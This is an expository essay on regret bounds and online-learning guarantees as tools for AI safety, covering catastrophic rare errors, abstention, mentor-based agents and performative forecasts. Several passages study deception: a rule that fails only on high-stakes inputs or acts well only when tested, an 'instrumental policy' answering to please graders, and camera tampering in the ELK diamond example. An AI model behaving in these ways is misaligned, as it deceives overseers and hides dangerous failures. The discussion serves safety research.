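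Kosoy has warned about what can happen when the list lacks an accurate model. She considered an AI that learns what its user wants by asking questions. The limit on its regret holds if it can model the user's beliefs accurately, but guarantees nothing if those beliefs are too complex for it. Such an AI might be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to infer that it shouldn't.

She therefore proposed a second guarantee, which would hold under much weaker assumptions. It compares the AI with a fairly safe baseline policy. One of the two is in control until some event occurs, and then the best policy by the user's standards takes over. The final outcome should be no worse if the AI was in control first than if the baseline was. Without the takeover, an AI could meet this guarantee by doing no harm now while destroying opportunities that a better system could have used later.

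An AI might be able to meet this standard by taking only actions that the user's answers have shown to be safe, and otherwise following the baseline. Kosoy wasn't sure this was feasible. A user who approves of an action may change their mind on hearing a counterargument, and no number of past answers can rule out that someone will find one.

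## Good averages and the single costly error

Even if the comparison class contains an excellent predictor, a regret bound limits how many more errors the learner makes than that predictor over a whole run. It doesn't restrict when those errors occur or how much harm each one does. This hardly matters for daily rain forecasts, but an AI that approves changes to a chemical reactor could handle 10,000 requests well and then approve one that destroys the plant.

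### Regret left over after training

Wei Dai raised this problem in his exchange with Christiano about iterated amplification. If a model's regret so far is 1,000 errors below the proved limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee.

Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge with 1,000 experts is guaranteed to make at most 186 more errors than the best expert. Suppose that after 9,800 rounds the learner has made only 10 more errors than the best expert. The guarantee still allows it to be wrong in 176 of the last 200 rounds if the best expert is right in all of them, and in all 200 if the best expert is wrong in 24.

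The theorem only rules out regret above the limit, and a particular algorithm may do much better. Hedge, for example, doesn't accumulate unused errors and then make them all later. Restarting the proof from its weights after 9,800 rounds shows that its final regret can't exceed about 105. This total includes the 10 errors so far, at most 93 from moving its weight to a different expert, and 2 from the random choices in the remaining rounds.

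Coming close to 105 would require the experts to be almost tied after 9,800 rounds and then all but one to be wrong together. Hedge would make about 93 errors before the one correct expert had most of the weight. Such shared errors would be unlikely among independent experts, but less so among models that learned from the same data and now face new conditions. If all 1,000 experts are wrong together, Hedge is wrong too and its regret doesn't rise.

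Dai had first suggested using up the regret during training. If the limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a learner that had already reached the limit of 186 after 10,000 rounds could fall behind by less than one more error over the next 100 rounds. Christiano called this "extremely infeasible". Developers would need to know the exact limit and find every mistake the model could make.

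He said he only wanted to use the bound on the average. If a model might fail 1,000 times in a row, developers can run it 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of training. This makes sense when searching for inputs that make model B behave dangerously, because a failure only wastes a test. Suppose the best tester in the class succeeds in 90% of searches and the bound leaves room for 1,000 extra failures. If we ignore the bound's slow growth, at least 800 of the next 2,000 searches will succeed, and at least 17,000 of the next 20,000.

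However, the searches protect against B's rare failures only if the best tester in the class can find them. If no tester can find the input that makes B fail, the model doing the searches can have zero regret while B passes every test.

Dai then asked about the models that people have to train directly. These might incur their remaining allowed regret after deployment, when human feedback could be far too slow. Christiano agreed, having already said that a system could perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until somebody retrained it, which is generally too late after a catastrophe. He hoped, as mentioned earlier, that people would need to answer only small questions or none. If that failed, he wasn't sure that any formal guarantee was possible, though he still expected to manage by training on a wider range of situations.

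Christiano and Dai ended up agreeing about what the theorem guarantees, but they were still unsure whether people could supply enough feedback in time. Christiano's defence depends on being able to run the task again, so Dai's objection still applies to any deployed system whose errors nobody can undo.

### A rule that has never been wrong

In the medicine factory described earlier, the AI offset its errors about contaminated batches by correctly predicting trivial sensor readings. A predictor that has made no errors so far can be just as dangerous.

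Suppose two rules for checking proposed changes to a reactor have both judged the same 9,999 proposals correctly. The first rule flags every dangerous change. The second does too, except that it approves anything involving the main cooling system, and nobody has yet proposed such a change. Both rules have zero regret. If an AI that follows the second rule then approves a change that destroys the plant, its total regret rises from 0 to 1, an average of 0.0001 per decision.

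Bayes' rule can't distinguish between the two rules either, because they gave the same probability to everything that happened. If the second rule started with 99% of the weight, perhaps because it was simpler to state, it still has 99% after 9,999 correct answers. A high posterior may therefore reflect only a high prior. The mixture of the two gives the accident a probability of 1%, so its log loss when the accident happens is 4.6, which equals the bound in the mixture proof.

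The second rule resembles the twin that copied a weather service until today, but its behaviour changes when the stakes are high rather than on a set date. This trigger is worrying because high-stakes decisions are rare, so training data may contain few of them, and because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in tests. The guardrail that goes by the most pessimistic plausible theory would refuse the change to the cooling system, but only if somebody had put the first rule on its list.

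Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, show with an example that a low error count can include a serious error. Suppose each input has 20 yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the roughly one million possible inputs is dangerous. A learner that always says "safe" until proved wrong will make only one mistake, but that mistake will be to call the dangerous input safe, which causes an accident.

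### Answering only when the experts agree

One remedy is to let the learner answer "I don't know". *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a strict version, called KWIK learning. With high probability, every answer the learner gives must be within ε of the truth. The learner may instead abstain and then see the right answer, but only a limited number of times.

The method is simple when the list of experts is finite and one of them is always right. The learner answers if all the remaining experts agree within ε. Otherwise it abstains, and afterwards it removes every expert that was wrong. In the table, five formulas predict a reactor's pressure, in bar, at settings the operator is considering. Here ε is 1 bar, and whenever the learner abstains, an engineer runs a slow but exact simulation.

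| Setting | A | B | C | D | E | Learner | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Not needed |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 30 | Abstains | 22 |
| 3 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 25 | Removed | 25 | Not needed |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 | Removed | Abstains | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | Removed | 35 | 35 | Removed | Abstains | 35 |
| 6 | Removed | Removed | 60 | 90 | Removed | Abstains | 60 |

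The learner abstains four times and then relies on C. It could not have abstained more than four times, because each abstention removes at least one of the five formulas and never the correct one. Before the sixth setting, C and D had identical records, so no method could have chosen between them on that basis. The KWIK learner didn't have to choose, because it abstained the first time they disagreed.

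The limit on abstentions can be small even when there are many possible questions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With 30 regulars, there are over a billion groups of drinkers but only 870 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. A learner that starts without knowing who they are will abstain at most 869 times before it can predict every fight.

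Abstentions become much more common when the experts state probabilities, because a single outcome can't prove a probability wrong. Suppose two experts disagree by more than 10 percentage points and the learner wants to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% reliability. Li and colleagues' method may abstain about 3,300 times before it can drop one of the experts.

The problem is even worse for richer classes of rules, such as those that give a yes only when every feature on some unknown list is present. With 40 possible features, a learner that may guess can find the list after at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong might have to abstain around a million times. In the example with one dangerous input, the learner that may never be wrong would have to abstain on every new input until it came across the dangerous one. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* recommends this kind of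 learning for high-stakes uses but concludes that it is hard to extend beyond small sets of experts and linear formulas.

Sayedi and colleagues show that, with a million rules, allowing one mistake reduces the maximum number of abstentions from 999,999 to about 1,400. In a simple version of their method, the learner goes with the majority if fewer than 1,000 rules disagree with it and otherwise abstains. Each abstention removes at least 1,000 rules, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, and the learner can then finish by the strict method. This gives at most about 2,000 abstentions in total, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the limit to about 1,400.

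This learner makes its mistake when only a small minority of the rules is right. If nearly all the rules approve a change to the cooling system and only a few reject it, the learner will approve the change.

The strict method also fails if none of the experts is right, because they may all agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) dropped the assumption that the class contains a correct predictor in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and found that learning could become much slower even for simple problems.

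Recent work studies a compromise in which most cases are ordinary but an opponent inserts strange ones. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but abstentions count only on ordinary cases. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows that a learner that knows how ordinary cases are distributed can average at most two abstentions that count against it, however long the run. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to d log T, where T is the number of rounds and d measures how flexible the class of rules is. With d at 10 and a million rounds, that is roughly 140 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

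A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't do nearly as well. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that over a million rounds an opponent can force it to make on the order of 1,000 mistakes or 1,000 needless abstentions. Both results assume that some rule in the class is always right. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) drops that assumption and measures the learner's errors relative to the best rule's. Guarantees like these would be good enough for a spam filter, but not for a system in which any one of 140 mistakes could be fatal.

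### Making the mistakes in simulation

Christiano suggested a different remedy in his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes*. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. During training, a judge can say whether any record of what an AI saw and did, real or invented, is catastrophic. Once the AI is in use, there is no time to ask the judge. The aim is to earn as much reward as the best of the policies in some class that never make a catastrophic decision.

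With unlimited computing power, developers could take any online learning algorithm and do the following before each real task.

1. Run the AI in every possible environment.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophe in any of them, add that case to the training data with a penalty and return to step 1.
3. If there are no catastrophes, let the AI begin the real task.

A regret bound is useful here because it limits how many times developers have to repeat step 2. The AI still makes mistakes, but it makes them in simulations, where they do no damage. Step 1 is the difficult part, because if an AI makes 100 yes-or-no observations during a task, there are about 10^30 possible sequences of observations to check.

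Christiano therefore proposed adversarial training, which replaces the full search with a second AI that tries to invent situations in which the first one fails. He thought this method had serious problems and wouldn't be enough by itself. It also depends on who judges the first AI's behavior, since a powerful AI might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano wanted the judge to be a team of people and AIs that was more competent than the AI being trained.

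He also assumed that some policy never leads to a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a disaster regardless of what the AI does. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem, because the judge should call a record catastrophic only if the AI made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. But the judge then has to decide whether a decision was terrible given what the AI could have known, which is harder than recognising a disastrous outcome.

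Adversarial training can also leave rare failures in a model. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. Testing it on 100,000 random inputs will reveal no failures about 90% of the time, but over ten million uses it will fail about ten times. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a case where developers have a good detector for catastrophic outputs, but it is impractical to run it on every output of the finished model. A good estimate of how often the detector would flag an output could show that the model is too dangerous to release, though it wouldn't identify the inputs that cause the failures.

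### Asking someone who knows what is safe

An AI that acts in the world may have no safe way to learn from its mistakes. If one button leads to permanent happiness and another to permanent misery, and nothing shows which is which, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) notes that many regret bounds do not capture this problem because they compare the agent with a better policy starting from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has pressed the wrong button then has no further regret, since no policy could do better from there.

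Kosoy's answer is delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent that learns from rewards can hand control to a human advisor and learn which actions are safe by watching the advisor, without trying them first. In the original version, the advisor never takes an action that loses value in the long term, and it has some chance of taking the best one. As Plaut and colleagues explain, the agent can eventually do better than the advisor under these conditions. However, the proof only covers finite numbers of hypotheses and possible situations, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of situations.

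An advisor who never loses long-term value must already respond to any approaching catastrophe in the best possible way. Kosoy considered this requirement too demanding and relaxed it in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*. The new version divides situations into safe ones, dangerous ones where a catastrophe is approaching, and corrupt ones, and the advisor has to meet the original standard only in the safe ones. Under some conditions, the agent will almost certainly prevent a catastrophe that the advisor alone would almost certainly fail to prevent.

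Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking each day until somebody takes the right countermeasure. An advisor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking it each day will be too late about 91% of the time. An agent that could work out the countermeasure in three days would be too late about 3% of the time.

A critic asked why we should expect an advisor to know which actions are safe. If the AI were halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who didn't understand reactors couldn't take over sensibly. Kosoy agreed the problem was real and suggested the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. The AI would learn to keep one too, and since the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without an explanation of it, neither would the AI. The critic replied that this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy hoped transparency would follow from the set-up, but had only a sketch of how.

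### How often an agent would have to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the usual goal of low average regret with a limit on the total risk of catastrophe. An average regret of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds would normally be a good result, but if it means a 1% risk of catastrophe in each round, the chance of getting through all 10,000 is about 2 in 10^44.

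They first show that asking for help isn't enough in general. Suppose situations fall into 20,000 equally common groups, and a mentor's advice about one group is no help with any other. Over a million rounds, an agent asks 10,000 questions. It never asks about at least half the groups, so it has to guess in at least 500,000 rounds and is wrong in about half of those. If each wrong guess has a one in 80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has at least a 96% chance of causing one, even if the mentor never would.

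The problem becomes solvable if advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for ordinary online learning. Hedge, an online learning algorithm, proposes an action. The agent takes it if the mentor has chosen that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. The agent also occasionally asks at random to keep Hedge's weights up to date. Hedge keeps the number of errors low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each error. As the planned number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the fraction of rounds in which it asks both fall to zero.

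Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some changes are permanent. They compare the agent's performance with what the mentor would have achieved from the same starting point, so an agent that makes an irreversible mistake gets no credit for doing as well as possible afterwards.

The number of questions an agent asks depends heavily on how many measurements it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million rounds if one measurement were enough, and about 530,000 if it took ten. The authors suggest that giving the agent some data in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

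The agent must also judge similarity perfectly, which no current method can do. If it described each proposed change to the reactor only by its cost and duration, a change to the cooling system might look familiar. The agent could then follow the rule that had never been wrong and cause the accident without asking anyone.

### An agent with a lot to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) designs an agent that becomes cautious without measuring similarity. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts by believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new can, by its own beliefs, gain it only a little but lose it a great deal. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

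For example, suppose L is 100 and the agent expects a reward of about 0.9 per step. It will hand over control once it estimates about a 2% chance of ending up permanently at −100. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, with regret that grows slightly faster than the number of steps to the power of two thirds. They also prove that it never causes a new kind of event before a mentor has, provided the event is simple to describe. This second result directly addresses the problem of a rule that fails only in a new kind of high-stakes situation. If nobody has ever changed the main cooling system, and L is large enough to cover this simple event, a mentor will have to make the first change. The guarantee doesn't cover events that take a long description to pick out, or a kind of harm that a mentor has already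 caused.

The agent isn't practical. It relies on a mixture of world models like Solomonoff's, which no computer can calculate, and the proof assumes that the true environment is one of those models. The agent also hands control to the mentors at random to learn what they can do, for stretches that grow longer but less frequent. With the theorem's schedule and an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

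In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor. In each round, it either does nothing and gets zero or follows an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 but may lose any amount. It knows that the policy works in familiar situations and that its results change gradually as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone.

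The cautious agent acts only in situations that are familiar enough, and stops acting in any region where results show that the policy does harm. If situations are independent draws from a fixed source, its average regret tends to zero. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent can't find out whether acting is worthwhile without risking a disaster.

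The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. That is usually true of a reactor, which can keep running at yesterday's temperature while the operators think, but not of a self-driving car on a motorway, which has to keep making decisions.

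## Unchecked answers and predictions that change what they predict

To calculate regret, we need both the predictor's loss and its rival's. If nobody ever learns the right answer to a question, we know neither. If people act on a forecast, a rival's forecast might have led to a different outcome, so the rival's loss would no longer be obvious. Long delays are also a problem, because an AI that makes one forecast a day about events ten years ahead will make about 3,650 forecasts before it can learn from the first outcome.

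### Learning what people would say

Suppose developers train an AI to make money on the stock market and to answer questions about the world. For the second task, they use only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, they want it to tell them about the merger. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano describes two policies the AI might learn from this training. Under the "intended policy", it honestly reports what it knows. Under the "instrumental policy", it gives whatever answers score well, for example by predicting what a person would say.

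A regret bound can't distinguish between these policies if they gave the same answers to every scored question, as with the two rules for checking changes to a reactor. After 10,000 such questions, the policies might disagree on all of the next 1,000, but those answers can't be included in the regret if nobody can check them. Scoring a random sample of answers, as Christiano proposed for iterated amplification, doesn't help if nobody can score the ones that matter.

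The wrong policy may even have the better record. If the people who wrote the training answers were wrong about 1% of the 10,000 questions, a policy that predicts their answers perfectly has no recorded errors, while a perfectly truthful one has 100. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's limit on regret is 59, so a learner that always told the truth would break the guarantee with a regret of 100.

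Christiano also worries that an AI that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer questions. To answer honestly, it may also have to learn how to translate its own concepts into human language. A reader added that a correct answer can have many wordings, so rewarding the AI for matching the one a person would choose also rewards it for predicting people. Christiano suggested penalising only answers that are unambiguously worse than another, but he thought this still had a lot of problems.

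*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show. If people use it to choose actions that lead to good pictures, they may choose one that tampers with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond on a pedestal. In one possible future the diamond is still there, and in another it is gone but the camera shows the same picture. Asked whether the diamond is there, an honest AI would say yes in the first case and no in the second, while an AI that answers as a person watching the screen would say yes in both.

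One suggestion was to reward answers that are harder to predict, because the honest answers vary more. However, an AI could also earn that reward by letting its answers depend on irrelevant details.

### The hope that the truth explains more

After years of conversations, Christiano had the impression that many optimistic machine learning researchers expected honesty to carry over to unchecked questions, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical. Bengio and colleagues are among the optimists. They expect their Predictor to favour true explanations of what people say, because one fact can account for many reports.

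For example, suppose 20 laboratories all report that a compound is flammable. If the reports were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all 20 being positive would be about one in a million. If the compound has a 50% chance of being flammable and each laboratory is right 90% of the time, that chance is about 6%. A predictor that includes the compound's flammability as a common cause of the reports therefore explains them far better than one that treats them separately.

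But "chemists believe the compound is flammable" could explain the 20 reports equally well. To tell the fact from the belief, the predictor needs other evidence, such as temperature measurements or records of warehouse fires. Bengio and colleagues argue that beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that a statement with the wrong meaning will fit badly with all the related data. This argument is good where facts leave evidence beyond what people say about them, but weaker where most of the data are opinions or where a widespread false belief is simple and consistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold knowledge that it can't express in words.

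To tell whether a predictor has learned to report facts or people's opinions, researchers need questions that people usually get wrong, where the researchers know the right answer but the training data don't state it. They could, for example, train a predictor only on text and measurements from before scientists corrected a common mistake. If the measurements already supported the correct view, a predictor that had learned to report facts should give that view a higher probability than scientists did at the time, while one that had learned to report opinions would repeat the mistake.

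In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed a kind of test that is easier to run. For example, trainers who speak only English could train a model on questions about French texts whose answers they can check, and a French speaker could then grade its answers to the other questions. Success would be encouraging, but it would not show that the model also answers honestly when nobody can check. If the model failed, developers could train on the failures, because "if you can test something, you can train it (at least a bit)", as Christiano wrote in the Arbital essay.

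Bengio has suggested checking that his system interprets statements the same way an ordinary language model does. This could catch large changes in meaning. But ordinary models learn to predict what people write, so a system that had learned to copy people would pass this check.

Researchers can already measure one kind of dishonesty. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes asking models for facts in a neutral context, then applying pressure and checking whether they contradict themselves. Models did contradict themselves, and the researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples of this and other kinds of dishonesty from eight model families. The test can't detect a model that gives the same popular but false answer both times.

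### A forecast that starts a bank run

When someone forecasts that a bank will fail, everybody eventually learns the outcome, but the forecast may have caused it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that can change what they predict, making themselves either true or false.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with $10,000 each. It keeps $2 million in cash and has lent out the rest. Every week, an AI publishes the probability that the bank will fail. If the forecast is below 20%, few people withdraw their money, and the bank has a 1% chance of failing for other reasons. If the forecast is 20% or more, 500 depositors demand their money back, a total of $5 million. The bank then fails unless the central bank lends it the missing $3 million in time, which happens in 30% of cases.

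A forecast of 1% is therefore correct, and so is a forecast of 70%. If the AI starts at 25% and adjusts its forecasts to match the outcomes, they will rise to 70% and stay there. The table shows what to expect if the AI publishes the same forecast for 100 such banks.

| Published forecast | Failures | AI's Brier total | Other forecast's Brier total on the same outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 48.6 |
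| 70% | 70 | 21.0 | 68.6 |

If these two forecasts are the comparison class, the AI has zero regret in both rows. An AI that publishes 70% appears to beat its rival by a wide margin, although the rival's forecast, if published, would have prevented 69 failures and scored 1.0.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced two terms for this difference. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would do better on the outcomes that the first one leads to. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when every forecast is scored on the outcomes it would itself lead to. Both forecasts in the table are stable, but only the 1% forecast is optimal. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) notes that the usual online guarantees give a version of stability, not optimality. Testing the forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because *Revisiting the Predictability of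 Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that no feasible test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods that look for stable forecasts sometimes end up at the forecast with the highest expected loss. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 0.8 times the published forecast. An AI that starts at 30% and keeps correcting itself will publish 34%, then about 37%, and approach 50%, the only stable forecast. The expected Brier score at 50% is 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an expected score of 0.10, because publishing them makes the outcome easier to predict.

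If we judge the AI only on the outcomes that occurred, we may not notice that it is causing bank failures. But if we reward it for accuracy after accounting for its own influence, it has as much reason to publish 100%, and see 90% of banks fail, as to publish 0%. Christiano preferred guarantees that take the outcomes as given, because they are usually easier to achieve and seemed more useful for controlling AI. Bengio and colleagues also want training to ignore a forecast's consequences. In their design, separate code uses criteria that people can inspect to choose among the forecasts that would be correct if published. For the bank in the table, it could choose 1% because fewer banks would fail.

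Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because people react to it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to public health measures and then looks wrong because they worked. Suppose a disease has an 80% chance of spreading if the forecast is below 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise, because people take precautions. Every forecast is off by at least 30 percentage points. Randomising made calibration possible when the weather couldn't depend on that day's random draw, but here people react to the number they see. Bengio and colleagues would publish the forecast with roughly the smallest error, which is just under 50%. If the precautions are a small burden, it would probably be better to publish 50%, which is less accurate but lowers the chance of spread from 80% to 10%.

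### What a rival would have caused

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when an opponent reacts to the learner. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a rival whose actions the opponent never sees, while the opponent keeps reacting to the learner. A learner could achieve low regret by provoking the opponent until every action is equally bad, which they describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

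They therefore define policy regret as the learner's total loss minus the total loss it would have had by following the best rival from the start. The two measures can favour opposite behaviour, as an example from Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, shows. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 4. The opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's last move. These are the results after 100 rounds.

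| Learner | Learner's loss | Rival policy | Rival's loss against the opponent's actual moves | Rival's loss if it had played instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 100 | Always defect | 0 | 297 |
| Always defects | 297 | Always cooperate | 397 | 100 |

A learner that always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 100 and no policy regret, while one that always defects has no ordinary regret and a policy regret of 197. A standard method such as Hedge compares losses one round at a time, so it will learn to defect.

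Low policy regret is the better goal here, but Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee it against an opponent with unlimited memory. In their proof, the opponent knows the learner's method but not its random choices.

1. The opponent picks an action that the learner has some probability p of taking in the first round.
2. If the learner takes that action, every action costs 1 point in every later round. Otherwise, every action is free forever.
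3. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). A rival that always took a different action would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to T.
4. Ordinary regret is zero, because all actions cost the same in any given round.

With two possible actions, the learner has at least a 50% chance of starting with one of them, and the opponent can make that one the trap. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected policy regret can therefore be about 5,000. It can't learn to avoid the trap because it discovers it only after falling in. A bank's depositors would be this kind of opponent if one alarming forecast permanently destroyed their trust.

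The problem becomes manageable if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The learner can group rounds into batches and repeat one action throughout each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only that action, so the learner sees the loss from taking it consistently. Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. With two actions, a memory of one round and batches of 75, their bound on policy regret is about 40,000 over a million rounds, or 0.04 a round. EXP3's bound on ordinary regret over the same number of rounds is about 3,100.

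Poland and Hutter had used a similar idea, giving the chosen expert control for gradually longer periods. Against tit for tat, a two-round period is enough to show that cooperation is better, because starting from mutual cooperation, cooperating twice loses 2 points and defecting twice loses 3. They prove that the learner's average loss eventually comes close to the best expert's, even if the experts include every computer program. But with the schedule in their proof, each period lasts only one round until the learner has made 65,535 choices.

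Their theorem also compares losses only on the history that occurred. They show this is enough for the best possible long-run result if some strategy can always bring the environment back to its best state within a fixed number of steps, as cooperating does with tit for tat. It isn't enough when mistakes are permanent, as with the button that leads to permanent misery. In Poland and Hutter's version, a learner starts in heaven and can pray or curse, and one curse sends it to hell forever, where it has no further regret.

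Poland and Hutter also considered a milder version, in which a learner in hell at step t can return to heaven by praying t times in a row. Their algorithm keeps trying other actions, so it will almost certainly end up in hell for good. It did better in simulations of chicken, a game in which each player tries to make the other give way. It learned to dominate any opponent that gives way after a fixed number of aggressive moves, but gave way to an opponent that learned faster. They doubted that any single balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones could be best everywhere.

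### When low regret is the wrong goal

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, argue that a rational agent shouldn't have to minimise ordinary regret. One of their examples is an adversarial offer. In a version with dollars, a program repeatedly chooses between $5 and a sealed box. Someone who can predict the program's choice puts $10 in the box if the program will take the $5, and leaves the box empty if the program will take the box.

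A program that takes the $5 in all of 1,000 rounds earns $5,000. Every box contains $10, so its regret against always taking the box is also $5,000. If it alternates between the two options, its regret and its earnings both fall to $2,500, and that regret is the lowest possible without randomising.

Randomising can remove the regret if nobody can predict the random choices. Suppose whoever fills the box can only run a copy of the program, and the copy makes its own random choices. A program that takes the $5 half the time then has no expected regret and earns an average of $5 a round, the same as if it always took the $5. Taking the $5 three quarters of the time would raise its average to about $5.63, but it would then have expected regret.

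Oesterheld and colleagues agree that AI systems can almost always randomise in practice, because an opponent would need to know the exact state of the machine to predict them, but they object to a standard of rationality that depends on this. They also give an example in which minimising regret is harmful even with randomisation. Let p be the probability that an agent chooses option A. Option A pays 25 + 50p dollars, and option B always pays 25p dollars more.

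| Probability of choosing A | Expected earnings | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25.00 | $0 |
| 50% | $56.25 | $6.25 |
| 100% | $75.00 | $25.00 |

The agent minimises its regret by always choosing B, which also minimises its earnings. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do. Some would choose B because, whatever p is, B pays at least as much as A. But an engineer choosing between two programs would surely want the one that earns $75. That program also has lower policy regret, since policy regret compares the agent with one that always chose A.

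Their alternative doesn't require knowing what reward an untaken option would have given. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis that repeatedly promises more than the agent expects, and can reject it only if it falls short of its promises in those tests. The agent's own estimates must not be too high on average. One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the action, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it has.

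If one option reliably pays at least a certain amount, and some hypothesis the agent considers can identify that option, the agent will eventually earn at least that amount on average. In the adversarial offer, it learns to take the $5 almost every time. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though under the theory they could also settle on defecting.

This is still a relative standard, because it depends on which hypotheses the agent considers, and it holds only in the long run. Suppose the bank-forecasting AI worked this way and was rewarded for a good Brier score. It would abandon the 70% forecast if one of its hypotheses was that publishing 1% would earn a better score, because tests would confirm this. But where a bank's chance of failing is 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast, forecasts of 0% and 100% would earn the same reward, and the agent could settle on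 either.

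## What is measured for today's AI forecasters

Organisations that test AI forecasters publish track records, not proofs. Most of these records compare AI systems with other forecasters, because a score means little until we know how hard the questions were. As Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Calibration can be measured without such a comparison, but a forecaster who knows nothing can achieve it. In 2026, the best AI systems roughly caught up with top human forecasters, but most of the systems tested did worse than market prices they could have copied.

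### Level with the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often call for judgement about one-off events.

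The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of those questions. The institute therefore adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. On a market question, it treats the market price as a probability and subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's.

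Suppose a superforecaster gives 85% to an event that the market prices at 90%, and an AI gives 70% to a different event priced at 60%. If both events happen, her Brier score is better, at 0.02 to the AI's 0.09. After the adjustment, however, she is 0.01 worse than the market and the AI is 0.07 better. The adjusted score is a forecaster's average regret relative to the market price alone. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute has to estimate their difficulty statistically.

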